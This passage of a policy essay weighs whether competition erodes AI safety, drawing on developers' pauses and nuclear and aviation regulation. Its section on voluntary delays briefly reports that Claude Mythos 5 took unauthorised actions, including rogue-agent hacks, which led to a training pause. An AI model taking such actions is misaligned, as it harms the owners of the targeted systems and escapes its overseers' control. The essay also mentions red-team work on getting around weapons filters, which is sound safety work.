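Both companies argued that a safeguard does less good if a rival offers the same dangerous ability without it, and neither gave lost business as the reason. For example, if one model already helps people build a weapon, locking down a second model prevents less harm. This argument is about the benefit of a precaution, so it would hold even for a company that had no fear of losing customers. A common rule would help here too, by restoring the benefit of each company's safeguards.

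The clauses show that three leading developers have thought about what to do if a rival is careless. But a company loses nothing by reserving a right it may never use, so the clauses don't show how much any of the three would lose by staying careful.

### What Moonshot gave up

Before the Chinese developer Moonshot released its Kimi K3.1 Pro model in October 2026, it removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, doubling its failure rate. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement it would otherwise have made on the test.

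Moonshot intended the measure to make its model worse at hacking, so the lower score puts it at a disadvantage only if buyers wanted that ability. Some presumably did, because security teams attack their own systems to find the weak points. The loss hardly matters to a company that uses the model to answer customers' emails. The hacking score doesn't measure how many buyers went elsewhere, or whether the model also became worse at ordinary programming.

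Still, Moonshot did this while trying to catch up with the American leaders. If every point of capability were decisive in this market, a company in that position would be among the least likely to give any up.

### The race to the top

Amodei's story about what recruits tell the companies they turned down is the main first-hand account of competition promoting safety. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and that the effect is stronger when the company setting the example is in the lead. He also calls the race to the bottom "very real". His account would be more convincing if he named a practice that spread this way, but he refers only to "practice X".

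The spread of safety frameworks is better evidence, because outsiders can check it. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that adopted one after Anthropic did, and describe these frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. Competition for staff and customers may explain some of the spread. Governments also contributed, since 16 companies promised at the May 2024 Seoul summit, hosted by Britain and South Korea, to publish such frameworks.

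A framework is also easy to copy. Competitors imitated the document, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind included their own conditions about rivals. If one company's example influences others as much as Amodei believes, it can lower standards as well as raise them. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use the February rewrite as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding anything in return.

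Consumers have rewarded Anthropic at least once. Atlas Daily, citing Axios, writes that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the days after the company refused the Pentagon's demands. However, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus listed the Pentagon among the risks to investors. The dispute seems to have pleased consumers but endangered business with a very large customer. It was also front-page news, whereas few people will ever hear how thoroughly a company tests whether its models could help someone make biological weapons.

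### Anthropic's commercial success

Anthropic's financial position suggests that caution need not ruin an AI developer. The company went public on 19 November 2026 in the largest initial share offering on record. The Associated Press reported that it sold about $81 billion of shares and ended its first day of trading worth roughly $1.75 trillion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company was profitable and had $131 billion on hand before the sale.

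This rules out the crudest version of the developers' argument, in which a company with a reputation for safety can't survive. It is much weaker evidence on whether safety helped. *Anthropic files to go public* credits much of the company's growth to its programming tools, which many engineering teams adopted because the model writes good code. Anthropic might have grown faster with fewer precautions. Or commercial success might lead to safety, because a rich company can afford precautions that a poorer one would skip. There are too few frontier developers, and they differ in too many ways, for a comparison between them to show whether safety helped.

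Anthropic may also have more to lose from an accident than its competitors. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst named Rolfes calls safety "central to its brand" and warns that a failure could damage the trust of business customers. A precaution that is financially worthwhile for Anthropic might therefore not be worthwhile for a developer that customers don't expect to be careful.

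Anthropic told investors that competition limited its caution. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the company kept to its September position that most pacing had to be industry-wide, and claimed it would lose to rivals if it didn't use AI to improve its own AI. Companies have legal reasons to list every danger they can think of in a prospectus, so these warnings deserve only moderate weight. Within about a month, Anthropic had gone further on its own than Mowshowitz expected.

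### Delays that no law required

Around the time of the February rewrite, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic has since slowed down more than once.

The first delay followed two incidents that came to light in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Anthropic stopped training its unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was the second leading developer, after OpenAI, to reveal such a pause. These pauses are weak evidence about ordinary precautions, because a company whose models have just attacked someone's computers has strong reasons to find out why, whatever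 its rivals are doing.

The six-week delay to pretraining in November is more informative. It pushed the start to January, mainly so that Anthropic could improve the next model's alignment and better protect its parameters from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that no incident had prompted the decision. According to a reader's comment on the post, Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

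Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). In the short run, the company may lose more customers from this pause than from the training delay, because a rival with a better model on sale can win them immediately.

Anthropic's policy probably did not require the training delay. After the November announcement, the company could expect to have a "highly capable" model soon, which meets part of the test in the appendix. But the promise to wait applies only if there is also clear evidence that no competitor is close, and a lead of only a few months would hardly provide that. There is also little sign that every competitor can show that its risks are contained. Anthropic seems to have chosen caution in a close race, even though it had declined to promise caution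 in that situation.

This counts against the strong claim that a developer cannot slow down alone. It does not show that a developer loses little by slowing down. The model that Anthropic begins to train in January will not be released for some time, and until then no one can tell whether customers waited for it.

Investors showed no obvious alarm. The shares had fallen below the offer price within a week of the listing, but Fortune reported that by 4 December, four days after the announcement, they stood about 45% above it. That price may not reflect investors' view of the announcement alone, because VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic also disclosed that day that its unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The finding was alarming for cryptographers, but it also showed shareholders what the company's future products could do.

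### Who benefits from the precaution

Much of this evidence looks contradictory only because "safety" covers different things. A business that uses an AI agent to manage its files will pay for one that doesn't delete them. Competition should encourage this kind of safety, which is the kind Tsoy's model of travel agencies and chatbots describes.

Protecting a model's parameters against theft benefits the public, but it also protects the developer's most valuable property, so developers have reason to do much of it without being required to. They have less reason to spend enough to keep out a foreign intelligence service, because much of the harm from such a theft would fall on other people. This fits Anthropic's policy, which lists security against theft by states as a recommendation for the industry rather than a commitment by the company.

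Filters against weapons misuse mostly benefit people who don't buy the product, and they can inconvenience customers. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its filters, presumably because a biologist with a legitimate question can trigger them. Even so, Anthropic remains committed to these protections regardless of what its rivals do, which suggests it considers the lost business tolerable.

Some work for the public's benefit barely weakens a developer's market position. Anthropic aimed to build a method for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters, and wanted it to do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished on 6 October, nearly three months early. The project used staff and computing power, but it did not delay any product.

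The developers' argument is most plausible for delays, because most of the benefit of a slower pace goes to the public and the rest of the industry, while customers notice only that the new model is late. The November delay is the best evidence against the argument so far, but it was a single delay by a company with a very large cash reserve and an unusual stake in its reputation. The recurring wait that Amodei wants the law to impose would be a greater burden, and Anthropic has so far tried only a 14-day version of it on its own.

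## Nuclear licensing

AI companies have not yet worked under a strict common rule for long enough to show how it changes their behaviour, but the owners of American nuclear power plants have done so for decades. They need federal permission to build a reactor and to run it, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can close a plant that breaks the terms of its licence and endangers the public. Their record is an imperfect test of whether a uniform rule can stop competition from eroding safety, because for most of those decades the owners hardly competed with each other.

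### How a plant gets and keeps its licence

The original procedure has two steps. A company first applies for a construction permit and gives the NRC a preliminary analysis of how the reactor would behave in an accident. The NRC's staff review the design, the independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards gives its opinion, and opponents can challenge the application at a hearing. When the plant is nearly finished, the company submits a final analysis and applies for an operating licence. Opponents can object at this stage too. The licence lasts up to 40 years, and the NRC can renew it.

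Under this procedure, a company can spend billions before it knows whether it may operate the plant. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion and never operated commercially, largely because state and local officials refused to help plan an evacuation. In 1989 the NRC added a combined licence, which settles most questions about construction and operation before building begins. Before loading fuel, the company must still show that the finished plant passes the tests listed in the licence.

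An AI law that covered only releases would be like requiring an operating licence but no construction permit. The developer would already have paid for the training run when it asked for approval, which would put pressure on the regulator to grant it. Amodei's November outline comes closer to a construction permit because it requires a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model.

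Once a plant is running, NRC employees called resident inspectors work on the site. The embedded evaluators that Amodei wants would have a similar job, though they might not work for the government. According to NEI Magazine, the NRC grades its inspectors' findings green, white, yellow or red, and a red finding, the most serious, normally leads to strong action. The NRC can order a plant to shut down if it is not meeting the conditions of its licence and poses an undue risk to the public, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

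### Monopolies that could pass on the bill

For the nuclear industry's first four decades, regulated utilities ran the reactors. Each had the exclusive right to supply electricity in its area, and a regulator set rates that covered its operating costs and gave it a return on its investment (Davis and Wolfram 2012, *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*).

Suppose a utility stopped its reactor for a week to replace a worn pump. It would run its coal and gas plants more, and the regulator would adjust its rates to cover the extra fuel. Its customers could not switch to a neighbouring utility that had put off the same repair. In the earlier two-firm example, a firm that skipped its safety programme gained 20 in business and saved 10 in costs. For these utilities, the gain in business was close to zero, and customers paid most of the safety costs.

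A good safety record from those years therefore can't show that licensing protected careful companies from careless rivals. The rates had already protected them.

The protection was never complete. In the 1980s, some state commissions refused to let utilities charge customers for the full cost of plants that had gone over budget. By the end of 1990, incentive schemes covered 60 reactors in 16 states. California, for example, paid the owner of the Diablo Canyon plant a fixed price for each unit of electricity, so the owner lost money whenever the plant stopped. But even these owners could not lose customers to a less careful utility.

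### When half the reactors had to compete

In the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition. Between 1999 and 2007, utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies, which had to sell their power at market prices. The other 55 stayed with regulated utilities. The NRC's safety rules applied to both groups, so comparing them shows the effect of competition under the same binding rules.

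The sales came fairly close to a random experiment. States usually decided for their whole electricity market, and in nearly all states either every reactor was sold or none was. The new owners therefore had little chance to pick the reactors that were safest or most likely to improve.

Davis and Wolfram used monthly data from 1970 to 2009 to compare the change in output at reactors after they were sold with the change over the same months at reactors that were not sold. Output at the sold reactors rose by about 10 percentage points of their capacity, mainly because they spent less time shut down. They ran for about two more weeks each year. Some of the sold reactors had been shut for long periods in the late 1990s, so part of the gain may have been a recovery from those shutdowns. When Davis and Wolfram excluded them, the gain was smaller but still large.

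Davis and Wolfram found about 30% fewer automatic emergency shutdowns, known as scrams, after reactors were sold, even though running them harder could have made them less safe. The result narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.09), but the estimate is precise enough to rule out an increase of more than about 5%.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, examined the same sales with more measures of safety. She compared changes at the sold reactors with changes at the others, adjusting for differences in size and technology. The sold reactors had fewer unplanned power changes of the kind that signal a malfunction, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions. Their workers also received less radiation. Hausman describes the individual estimates as noisy because unsafe events are rare.

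Lei and Tsai's *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019) casts doubt on the improvement. After correcting what they considered problems in the data and method, they found a much smaller effect on unplanned emergency shutdowns, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman responded in a 2019 *Comment* in the same journal. Neither side found the deterioration that some policymakers had feared at the time of the sales.

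This counts against a general claim that competition erodes safety even where a strong regulator enforces a minimum standard. The likely reason is that safety and profit mostly went together. Picker (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry*, puts the profit from an extra hour of operation at about $120,000 for a typical plant, so a month's closure costs about $86 million. Hausman suggests that the new owners improved maintenance and management to avoid such losses, while regulated utilities had less reason to do so.

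Some of that incentive came from the NRC. A broken pump stops a reactor whether or not the regulator acts, but a plant with a poor safety record also risks being ordered to close for a long time. Hausman stresses that her explanation depends on a regulator that can shut unsafe plants, and that her result might not hold under weaker rules.

A dangerous ability that the developer never tested for does not stop an AI model from earning money. A reactor owner's revenue already depends partly on safety, but for many AI precautions a regulator would have to create that link. The power to block a model would do this.

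### What the comparison could not measure

The reactor studies measure fairly common events, while the case for AI regulation mostly concerns catastrophes. If 48 reactors ran for ten years, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a meltdown per year, the expected number of meltdowns would be about 0.05. If competition doubled the risk, the expected number would be about 0.1, and there would most likely still be no meltdown. Hausman had to assume that small incidents and catastrophes rise and fall together.

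That assumption can fail if the new owners saved money on something that rarely matters. Employment fell by 18% between the late 1990s and 2002 at the only six sold plants where Davis and Wolfram could follow it, and by about 6.5% at 24 plants that utilities kept. The sample is tiny and the utilities may have employed too many people, but spare staff are useful in an emergency.

Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, worry about times when shutting down a reactor is unusually expensive. A nuclear plant costs about $15 per megawatt-hour to run. Wholesale prices averaged $50 to $60 but reached $3,000 in Texas in the summer of 2011. A 1,000-megawatt reactor makes about $45,000 an hour above its running costs at $60 and almost $3 million at $3,000. An owner who would normally shut down to check a strange vibration might wait until the price fell. A regulated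 utility has less to gain from waiting because its rates are based on its costs.

Competition may therefore encourage safety on most days but discourage it on a few very profitable ones. AI developers who think that a few months could decide who leads the industry perhaps face incentives closer to those of a plant owner during the Texas summer than in an average week. Hausman adds that an owner may skip repairs at a plant that is about to close, since it has few future profits to protect. A developer running out of money might neglect safety for the same reason.

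### A bill that every owner shares

Nuclear companies also have a financial interest in each other's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, each large reactor carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. The insurance and contributions together come to about $16 billion. The total was about $660 million when Dubin and Rothwell studied the Act's effect on safety incentives in *Preparing for the Improbable* (1987).

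The effect on those incentives is mixed. A company with two reactors could owe $332 million for an accident at another company's plant, so it has a reason to care how other companies run their plants. But it would owe the same amount for an accident at one of its own. A careless company would also lose its reactor, but the $332 million charge does not reward any company for being more careful than the rest.

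The law also limits what the industry must pay in total. The Japanese government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion and several times the American pool. Hausman regards limited liability as a clear reason why plant owners' own incentives are inadequate and strict safety rules are necessary. A shared fund for AI accidents could pay victims more than one developer could, but safety rules would still be necessary for the same reason.

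### Inspectors from the industry

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The public blamed nuclear power in general, and the other owners realised that one more bad accident could close all their plants. As the head of Detroit Edison told his fellow chief executives, "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". That December, the owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. The fullest account of INPO is Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

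Taylor and Wolak explain how INPO puts pressure on a company. Its teams visit each plant, examine the equipment, procedures and management, and report to the company's chief executive in person. At an annual meeting, INPO's president shows all the chief executives how every plant scored, from 1, the best, to 5. One executive described this to Rees as "management by embarrassment". Bad grades also raise a plant's insurance costs, according to *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, a 2015 presentation by Ellis, a former head of INPO.

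INPO's biggest early success was at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Its inspectors found that the managers would not enforce proper standards, and a year later they found serious problems again. A stern letter and a private meeting did not solve them. INPO then formed a panel from the industry, whose harsh report led the company's board to push its top managers into early retirement. Safety improved under their successors. But the NRC had ordered the plant to shut in March 1987 after learning that operators were sleeping in the control room, so the reactors were earning nothing while the board decided how to respond to its peers' criticism.

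Taylor and Wolak count INPO among several reasons why American plants became safer and more productive. The plants produced less than half of their potential output in the early 1970s and about 91% in 2010. Unplanned shutdowns fell faster after Three Mile Island, and fell most at the plants that had been worst. Pressure on the worst plants should have this effect, but the NRC also changed its oversight after the accident, so the improvement can't all be attributed to INPO.

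INPO at first sent its inspection reports to the whole industry and softened their language to spare the companies. It now shows each report only to the plant's owner, and Ellis has argued that this made discussions more candid. AI laws that require developers to publish evaluations could similarly lead to softened reports. However, the public needs to know whether inspectors are competent, and confidential reports don't help it find out.

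Thomas's plan for a self-regulatory organisation would ask AI developers to police one another in a similar way. Ellis lists several reasons why other industries struggle to copy INPO, and nearly all of them apply to AI. Utilities mostly served separate regions, used essentially the same technology and had no trade secrets to protect, so an engineer from one plant could inspect another without learning anything that would take away its customers. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a national commission recommended that oil companies create a body like INPO. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* notes that oil executives worried about the security of their proprietary techniques. Frontier AI developers have at least as much proprietary information to protect, although, like the utilities, they fear that one company's accident could turn the public against all of them.

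Successful self-regulation can also make a government regulator less active. According to *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022), the industry resisted inspections of its management practices, and in the mid-1980s the NRC deferred to INPO's initiatives in that area. Poor management was central to the worst lapse of the next two decades.

### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a pineapple-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid had leaked from cracked tubes and eaten through six inches of carbon steel, probably over several years. Only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held in the pressurised cooling water, and it had begun to bulge and crack. GAO considered the corrosion the industry's most serious safety issue since Three Mile Island. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had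 failed, the core would probably have melted.

The licensing system had the means to find the corrosion. Resident inspectors saw boric acid on the lid and knew it was clogging air monitors, but they didn't realise what this could mean and didn't fully report it to colleagues who might have. The NRC also rated the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, as a good performer during those years, so it inspected less and asked fewer questions.

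The NRC then came close to finding the problem in time. After another plant discovered cracked tubes, the agency asked the operators of Davis-Besse and similar reactors to inspect theirs by the end of 2001 or explain why they were safe without an inspection. Inspecting the tubes required shutting down the reactor, and FirstEnergy wanted to wait until the end of March 2002, when it planned to stop for refuelling. The NRC's staff drafted an order to shut the plant, but the agency never issued it and instead agreed with FirstEnergy on a mid-February shutdown.

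GAO could not establish why the NRC thought it acceptable to delay the shutdown. The agency had no guidance on when to shut a plant, so it used its guidance for licence changes, but did not always follow it. GAO's consultants found that the NRC's estimate of the risk was too low, and even that estimate was above the level the agency normally accepted. ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant* reports that the NRC's Inspector General concluded that staff had allowed the delay largely because they worried about what a shutdown would cost FirstEnergy. The NRC's chairman sharply criticised that conclusion. If the Inspector General was right, the financial pressure on the company also influenced the regulator's decision.

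FirstEnergy later concluded that its managers had focused on production and done the minimum that the rules required. Competition can't explain much of this, because Ohio did not open its electricity market until January 2001, and most of the corrosion probably happened while the state still set the plant's rates. Stopping a reactor is expensive even for a monopoly, and that absolute cost was enough to keep Davis-Besse running. An AI developer with a finished model and impatient investors would feel the same pressure even if every rival had to take the same tests.

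The NRC was tougher once it knew about the hole. It kept the plant closed for two years, which cost FirstEnergy about $600 million in repairs and replacement power. The agency also fined the company $5.45 million, its largest fine ever but less than 1% of the cost of the closure. GAO recommended that the NRC write guidance for shutdown decisions, and the NRC disagreed. A law that lets a government block AI models should probably state in advance which test results require a halt, so that officials don't have to decide while a developer tells them what each week of delay costs.

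### What licensing cost

By Ellis's count, American utilities ordered 237 reactors between 1965 and 1978, and 97 of them were cancelled. The industry then went decades without completing a newly ordered reactor, until two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024. They were about seven years late and cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate.

*Nuclear Power* (2026), from the free-market research institute AIER, blames regulation for the cost overruns and proposes letting markets determine safety and insurance instead of federal rules. Regulation did raise costs. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required changes to half-built plants, and a builder that has to replace pipework pays for it twice while interest accumulates on its loans.

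But orders had stopped before the accident, as growth in electricity demand slowed and interest rates rose. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributes more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, which holds in radiation, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase. Poor management was also a large part of the trouble at Vogtle, where work began before the design was complete and the supplier, Westinghouse, went bankrupt during construction.

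No one has a convincing single figure for regulation's share. The cost of a rule is hard to separate from the cost of complying with it badly, and some of the supervision that Eash-Gates and colleagues count as a soft cost may exist because inspectors demand it.

Paperwork is cheap for a plant that is already running. The American Action Forum, a think tank that generally favours less regulation, estimates that it costs each plant $8.6 million a year, which is about three days' profit at $120,000 an hour. Delay and redesign cost far more. If AI licensing worked the same way, Sacks's complaint about queues would be more serious than his complaint about fixed costs, at least for large developers.

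More rules don't always make a technology safer. Nichols and Wildavsky argued in *Nuclear Power Regulation* that each new safety device interacts with the rest of a plant and can create a new hazard. Rules can also shift demand to more dangerous alternatives. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission treated all reactor owners alike, but its rules did not bind the coal and gas plants that sold the same electricity. Air pollution from coal has killed far more people than American nuclear power. To the extent that licensing pushed utilities from uranium to coal, it made electricity more dangerous. A strict AI rule would do similar damage if it moved customers to developers who didn't have to follow it.

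### The reforms of 2024 to 2026

Congress and President Trump have both tried to speed up licensing. The ADVANCE Act, which became law in July 2024, required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that it would regulate efficiently and not limit nuclear power unnecessarily. It also lowered fees for advanced reactor applicants. Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 went further by setting an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors and ordering the agency to rewrite its regulations.

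The NRC finished the first major change to its reactor rules under that order in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), companies can now support their applications with data from reactors that the Departments of Energy and War have tested. They still have to meet the NRC's requirements and point out any differences between the test reactor and the commercial one. This seems sensible, because the regulator avoids repeating work but still makes the decision.

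At the end of October the NRC also completed a rule on contested hearings. Newsroom America reports that the agency aims to resolve most cases in about a year and the simplest in about six months. Those timelines would be quick for a reactor that may run for 60 years, but for an AI model, even six months could be longer than its developer's lead over foreign competitors.

A change announced on 12 November is riskier. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) describes a rule that concentrates the independent expert committee's reviews on novel designs and other issues important to safety. The committee's chairman supports the rule, and experts' time is scarce. But the Davis-Besse reactor had an ordinary design and a type of problem the NRC already knew about, so a design's familiarity does little to guarantee its safety.

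The order also directs the NRC to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*. Congress created the NRC in 1974 partly because its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had both promoted and regulated the industry. Looser rules would leave the owners' relative positions largely unchanged, because they would apply to every owner. A common rule protects careful companies only from being undercut by competitors who would otherwise fall below its standard, and a government can lower that standard.

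The broadest changes were still unfinished that autumn. In July the NRC had proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing. Patel (2026) wrote in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* that it might be the most consequential in a generation. In September the agency proposed further changes to licensing and oversight. Trump's order had given it until November 2026 to issue final rules.

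## Aircraft certification

Boeing and Airbus compete for the same orders, and airlines compete for the same passengers, all under common safety rules. That makes aviation a better test than nuclear power of the argument that uniform rules remove the competitive disadvantage of safety, since nuclear plant owners could rarely take customers from each other. Aviation companies also asked for federal regulation, as AI developers did a century later.

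### What the industry wanted in 1926

In the early 1920s, anyone in the United States could buy a surplus army plane for a few hundred dollars and sell rides in it. No law required the pilot to hold a licence or the plane to pass an inspection. TIME's *Aeronautics Dangerous Gypsies* gives accident figures for 1922 from the Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce, a trade association. Americans operated about 1,200 civilian planes that year. Established companies owned half of them and had 12 accidents, while the "gypsy" pilots, who picked up passengers wherever they could, had 122.

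If the gypsy fliers flew the other half of the planes, each of their planes was about ten times as likely to have an accident. This ratio is only a rough guide, because the chamber represented the established companies and its figures leave out how often each group flew. But the companies had a real problem. According to TIME, the public seemed to accept every machine as airworthy and every pilot as skilled, so a company that paid for inspections and repairs could not easily show passengers the difference. Leland thought a minimum standard could help in this kind of situation.

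In *Taking Off*, Johnson (2011) describes what the companies hoped to get from a federal law. Manufacturers expected airworthiness certificates to weed out unsafe designs and persuade the public to trust the rest. Airlines feared that without one they would face different rules in every state. Both wanted the government to build a national network of airways, which are marked routes with beacons and emergency landing fields. Downs points out in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926* that the new airlines also had no liability insurance.

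The companies argued for regulation mainly on the grounds of public confidence. Losing business to careless rivals was not a major part of their case, although removing unsafe designs would have helped the better manufacturers. Johnson finds "virtually no competition between airlines" in those years, because the industry was tiny and carrying passengers lost money.

Commerce Secretary Herbert Hoover used an argument about competition to justify federal spending on airways. In a September 1926 speech, he said that no private company would pay for beacons and landing fields, because all its competitors could use them for free. A beacon is like the lighthouse in Schelling's article.

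Hoover's advisers also worried about foreign competition. Papers Past's *America Left Behind*, a newspaper report from November 1925, says that his aviation committee thought every other important nation was pulling ahead of the United States in commercial flying. The committee's remedies included a federal bureau of civil aeronautics. Sacks fears that testing AI models would let China move ahead, whereas Hoover's committee expected a regulator to help America catch up. The committee's view made sense because the aviation industry's main problem was that people were afraid to fly, a problem AI developers have not had with their own products, at least so far.

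Hoover once called aviation "the only industry that favors having itself regulated by the federal government". Lee (1984), in *Herbert Hoover and the Development of Commercial Aviation, 1921–1926*, considers this hyperbole, since other industries wanted regulation too. Not everyone in aviation favored regulation, either. The trade magazine *Aviation* warned manufacturers and operators that strict regulation might seriously affect the growth of commercial flying (Aviation Week, 1925). The following March, it published opinions from pilots who opposed regulation (Aviation Week, 1926).

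President Calvin Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926. According to the FAA, he did so at the urging of industry leaders, who believed the aeroplane could not reach its full commercial potential without federal action. The act required the Commerce Department to license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents. It also gave the Secretary of Commerce a duty "to foster air commerce", and a duty to promote aviation stayed in federal law until 1996.

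The 1926 Act is therefore a good precedent for Lehane's argument that safeguards help a technology win public trust, but it does little to support the claim that careful companies need protection from being undercut.

### Three certificates and who checks them

A manufacturer needs three kinds of approval from the FAA to sell airliners in the United States. A type certificate shows that the design meets the safety standards. A production certificate shows that the factory can reliably build copies of that design. Each plane then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the design and is in condition to fly safely.

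The design standards include numerical limits on the probability of failures. Engineers classify each possible failure by the worst harm it could do. A failure that would probably destroy the plane is "catastrophic", and the manufacturer must show that it is extremely improbable, which the FAA takes to mean about once in a billion flight hours. No single fault may cause a catastrophic failure, however unlikely the fault is. The probability limits are looser for less serious failures.

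If a sensor gives a false reading once in 100,000 hours, and that reading could crash the plane, the design fails at 10,000 times the allowed rate. If a crash required two such sensors to fail in the same hour, and they failed independently, the chance would be 1 in 10 billion and the design would pass. But the classification of the failure can matter more than this arithmetic, because if the manufacturer decides that pilots would easily correct the error, the failure moves to a milder class and one sensor may be enough.

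The FAA estimates that certifying a new aircraft type takes five to nine years, while amending a type certificate to cover a modified version of an existing plane takes three to five. The parts a manufacturer changes significantly must normally meet the latest standards, but many other parts can stay under older ones, and the FAA can grant exceptions where compliance would be impractical. This saves effort on designs that have flown safely for decades, but it also gives companies a reason to keep modifying an old design instead of replacing it.

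The FAA delegates most of the checking. Congress has let it delegate this work to private individuals since 1950, because the government could never employ enough specialists. Since 2009 Boeing has held an Organization Designation Authorization, which lets its employees decide on the FAA's behalf whether many parts of a design comply. During the 737 MAX review, about 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw them.

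These Boeing employees know the product and have far more access than an outside tester would, but Boeing pays and promotes them. Karpf's objection that embedded evaluators will depend on the company for money or future jobs therefore applies most strongly to them.

### Cheaper fares under the same safety rules

Until 1978, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which routes an American airline could fly and what it could charge. Airlines competed on meals and schedules, but they couldn't undercut each other. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 removed the controls on routes and fares but left the FAA's safety rules in place. If price competition erodes safety even under common rules, the accident rate should have risen, or at least stopped falling.

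Airline accident rates kept falling after deregulation. In the *Concise Encyclopedia of Economics*, the economist Alfred Kahn put the rates from 1979 to 1990 at 20% to 45% below their averages for the six or twelve years before deregulation, depending on the measure. Kahn wasn't neutral, since he had chaired the Civil Aeronautics Board and campaigned to deregulate the airlines. Nancy Rose, an economist who had not been part of that campaign, reviewed the evidence in *Fear of Flying?* (1992) and also found that the long decline in accidents had continued.

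The comparison can't isolate the effect of deregulation, because jets, navigation and pilot training were all improving at the same time. Accidents might have fallen faster without deregulation. The studies of nuclear plants could compare reactors that states had exposed to competition with reactors they had not, but Congress deregulated all the big airlines at once. The airline figures rule out a large deterioration in safety, but not a small one concealed by better technology.

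In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Rose studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and tested whether an airline's operating margin in one year predicted its accidents in the next, allowing for how much it flew and other differences. Less profitable airlines went on to have more accidents, and the link was strongest among the smaller ones. Using the previous year's margin matters because a crash can itself cause losses. Bad management might still cause both low profits and accidents, so the study doesn't prove that a lack of money made airlines less safe.

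All 35 airlines were subject to the FAA's rules. If Rose's interpretation is right, companies under a common rule still differ in how far they exceed its minimum, and those in financial trouble exceed it by less. Competition could therefore reduce safety indirectly by reducing profits, even if the average effect of deregulation was too small to detect.

Passengers punish airlines for crashes less than one might expect. In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (1988), Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman studied fatal accidents between 1960 and 1985. The airline's shares lost about 1% of their value on average, far less than the accident cost society. If that was the whole penalty, the market alone did not give airlines enough reason to be careful, and much of their safety was presumably due to the FAA's rules.

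Airline safety rules weren't uniform at first. After deregulation, the big airlines gave up many small-town routes to commuter airlines, which flew planes with 30 seats or fewer under looser standards and had a worse accident record. In 1995 the FAA extended the main airline rules to scheduled planes with ten or more seats. The exemption for small airlines had become more important as they took over business from large ones. The same could happen under an AI law that exempts companies below a high revenue threshold.

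American passenger airlines operating under the main safety rules had no crash that killed more than one person between February 2009 and January 2025. Throughout that period, airlines were free to set their own fares, and several went bankrupt. Strong competition is therefore compatible with very high safety when the rules are strong and the technology is well understood.

### How the 737 MAX got its certificate

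In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its most popular jet with more efficient engines. The following July, American Airlines, long a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus planes. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but within weeks decided to put new engines on the 737, which was quicker and cheaper. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the most detailed account of what followed, describes "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with the A320neo.

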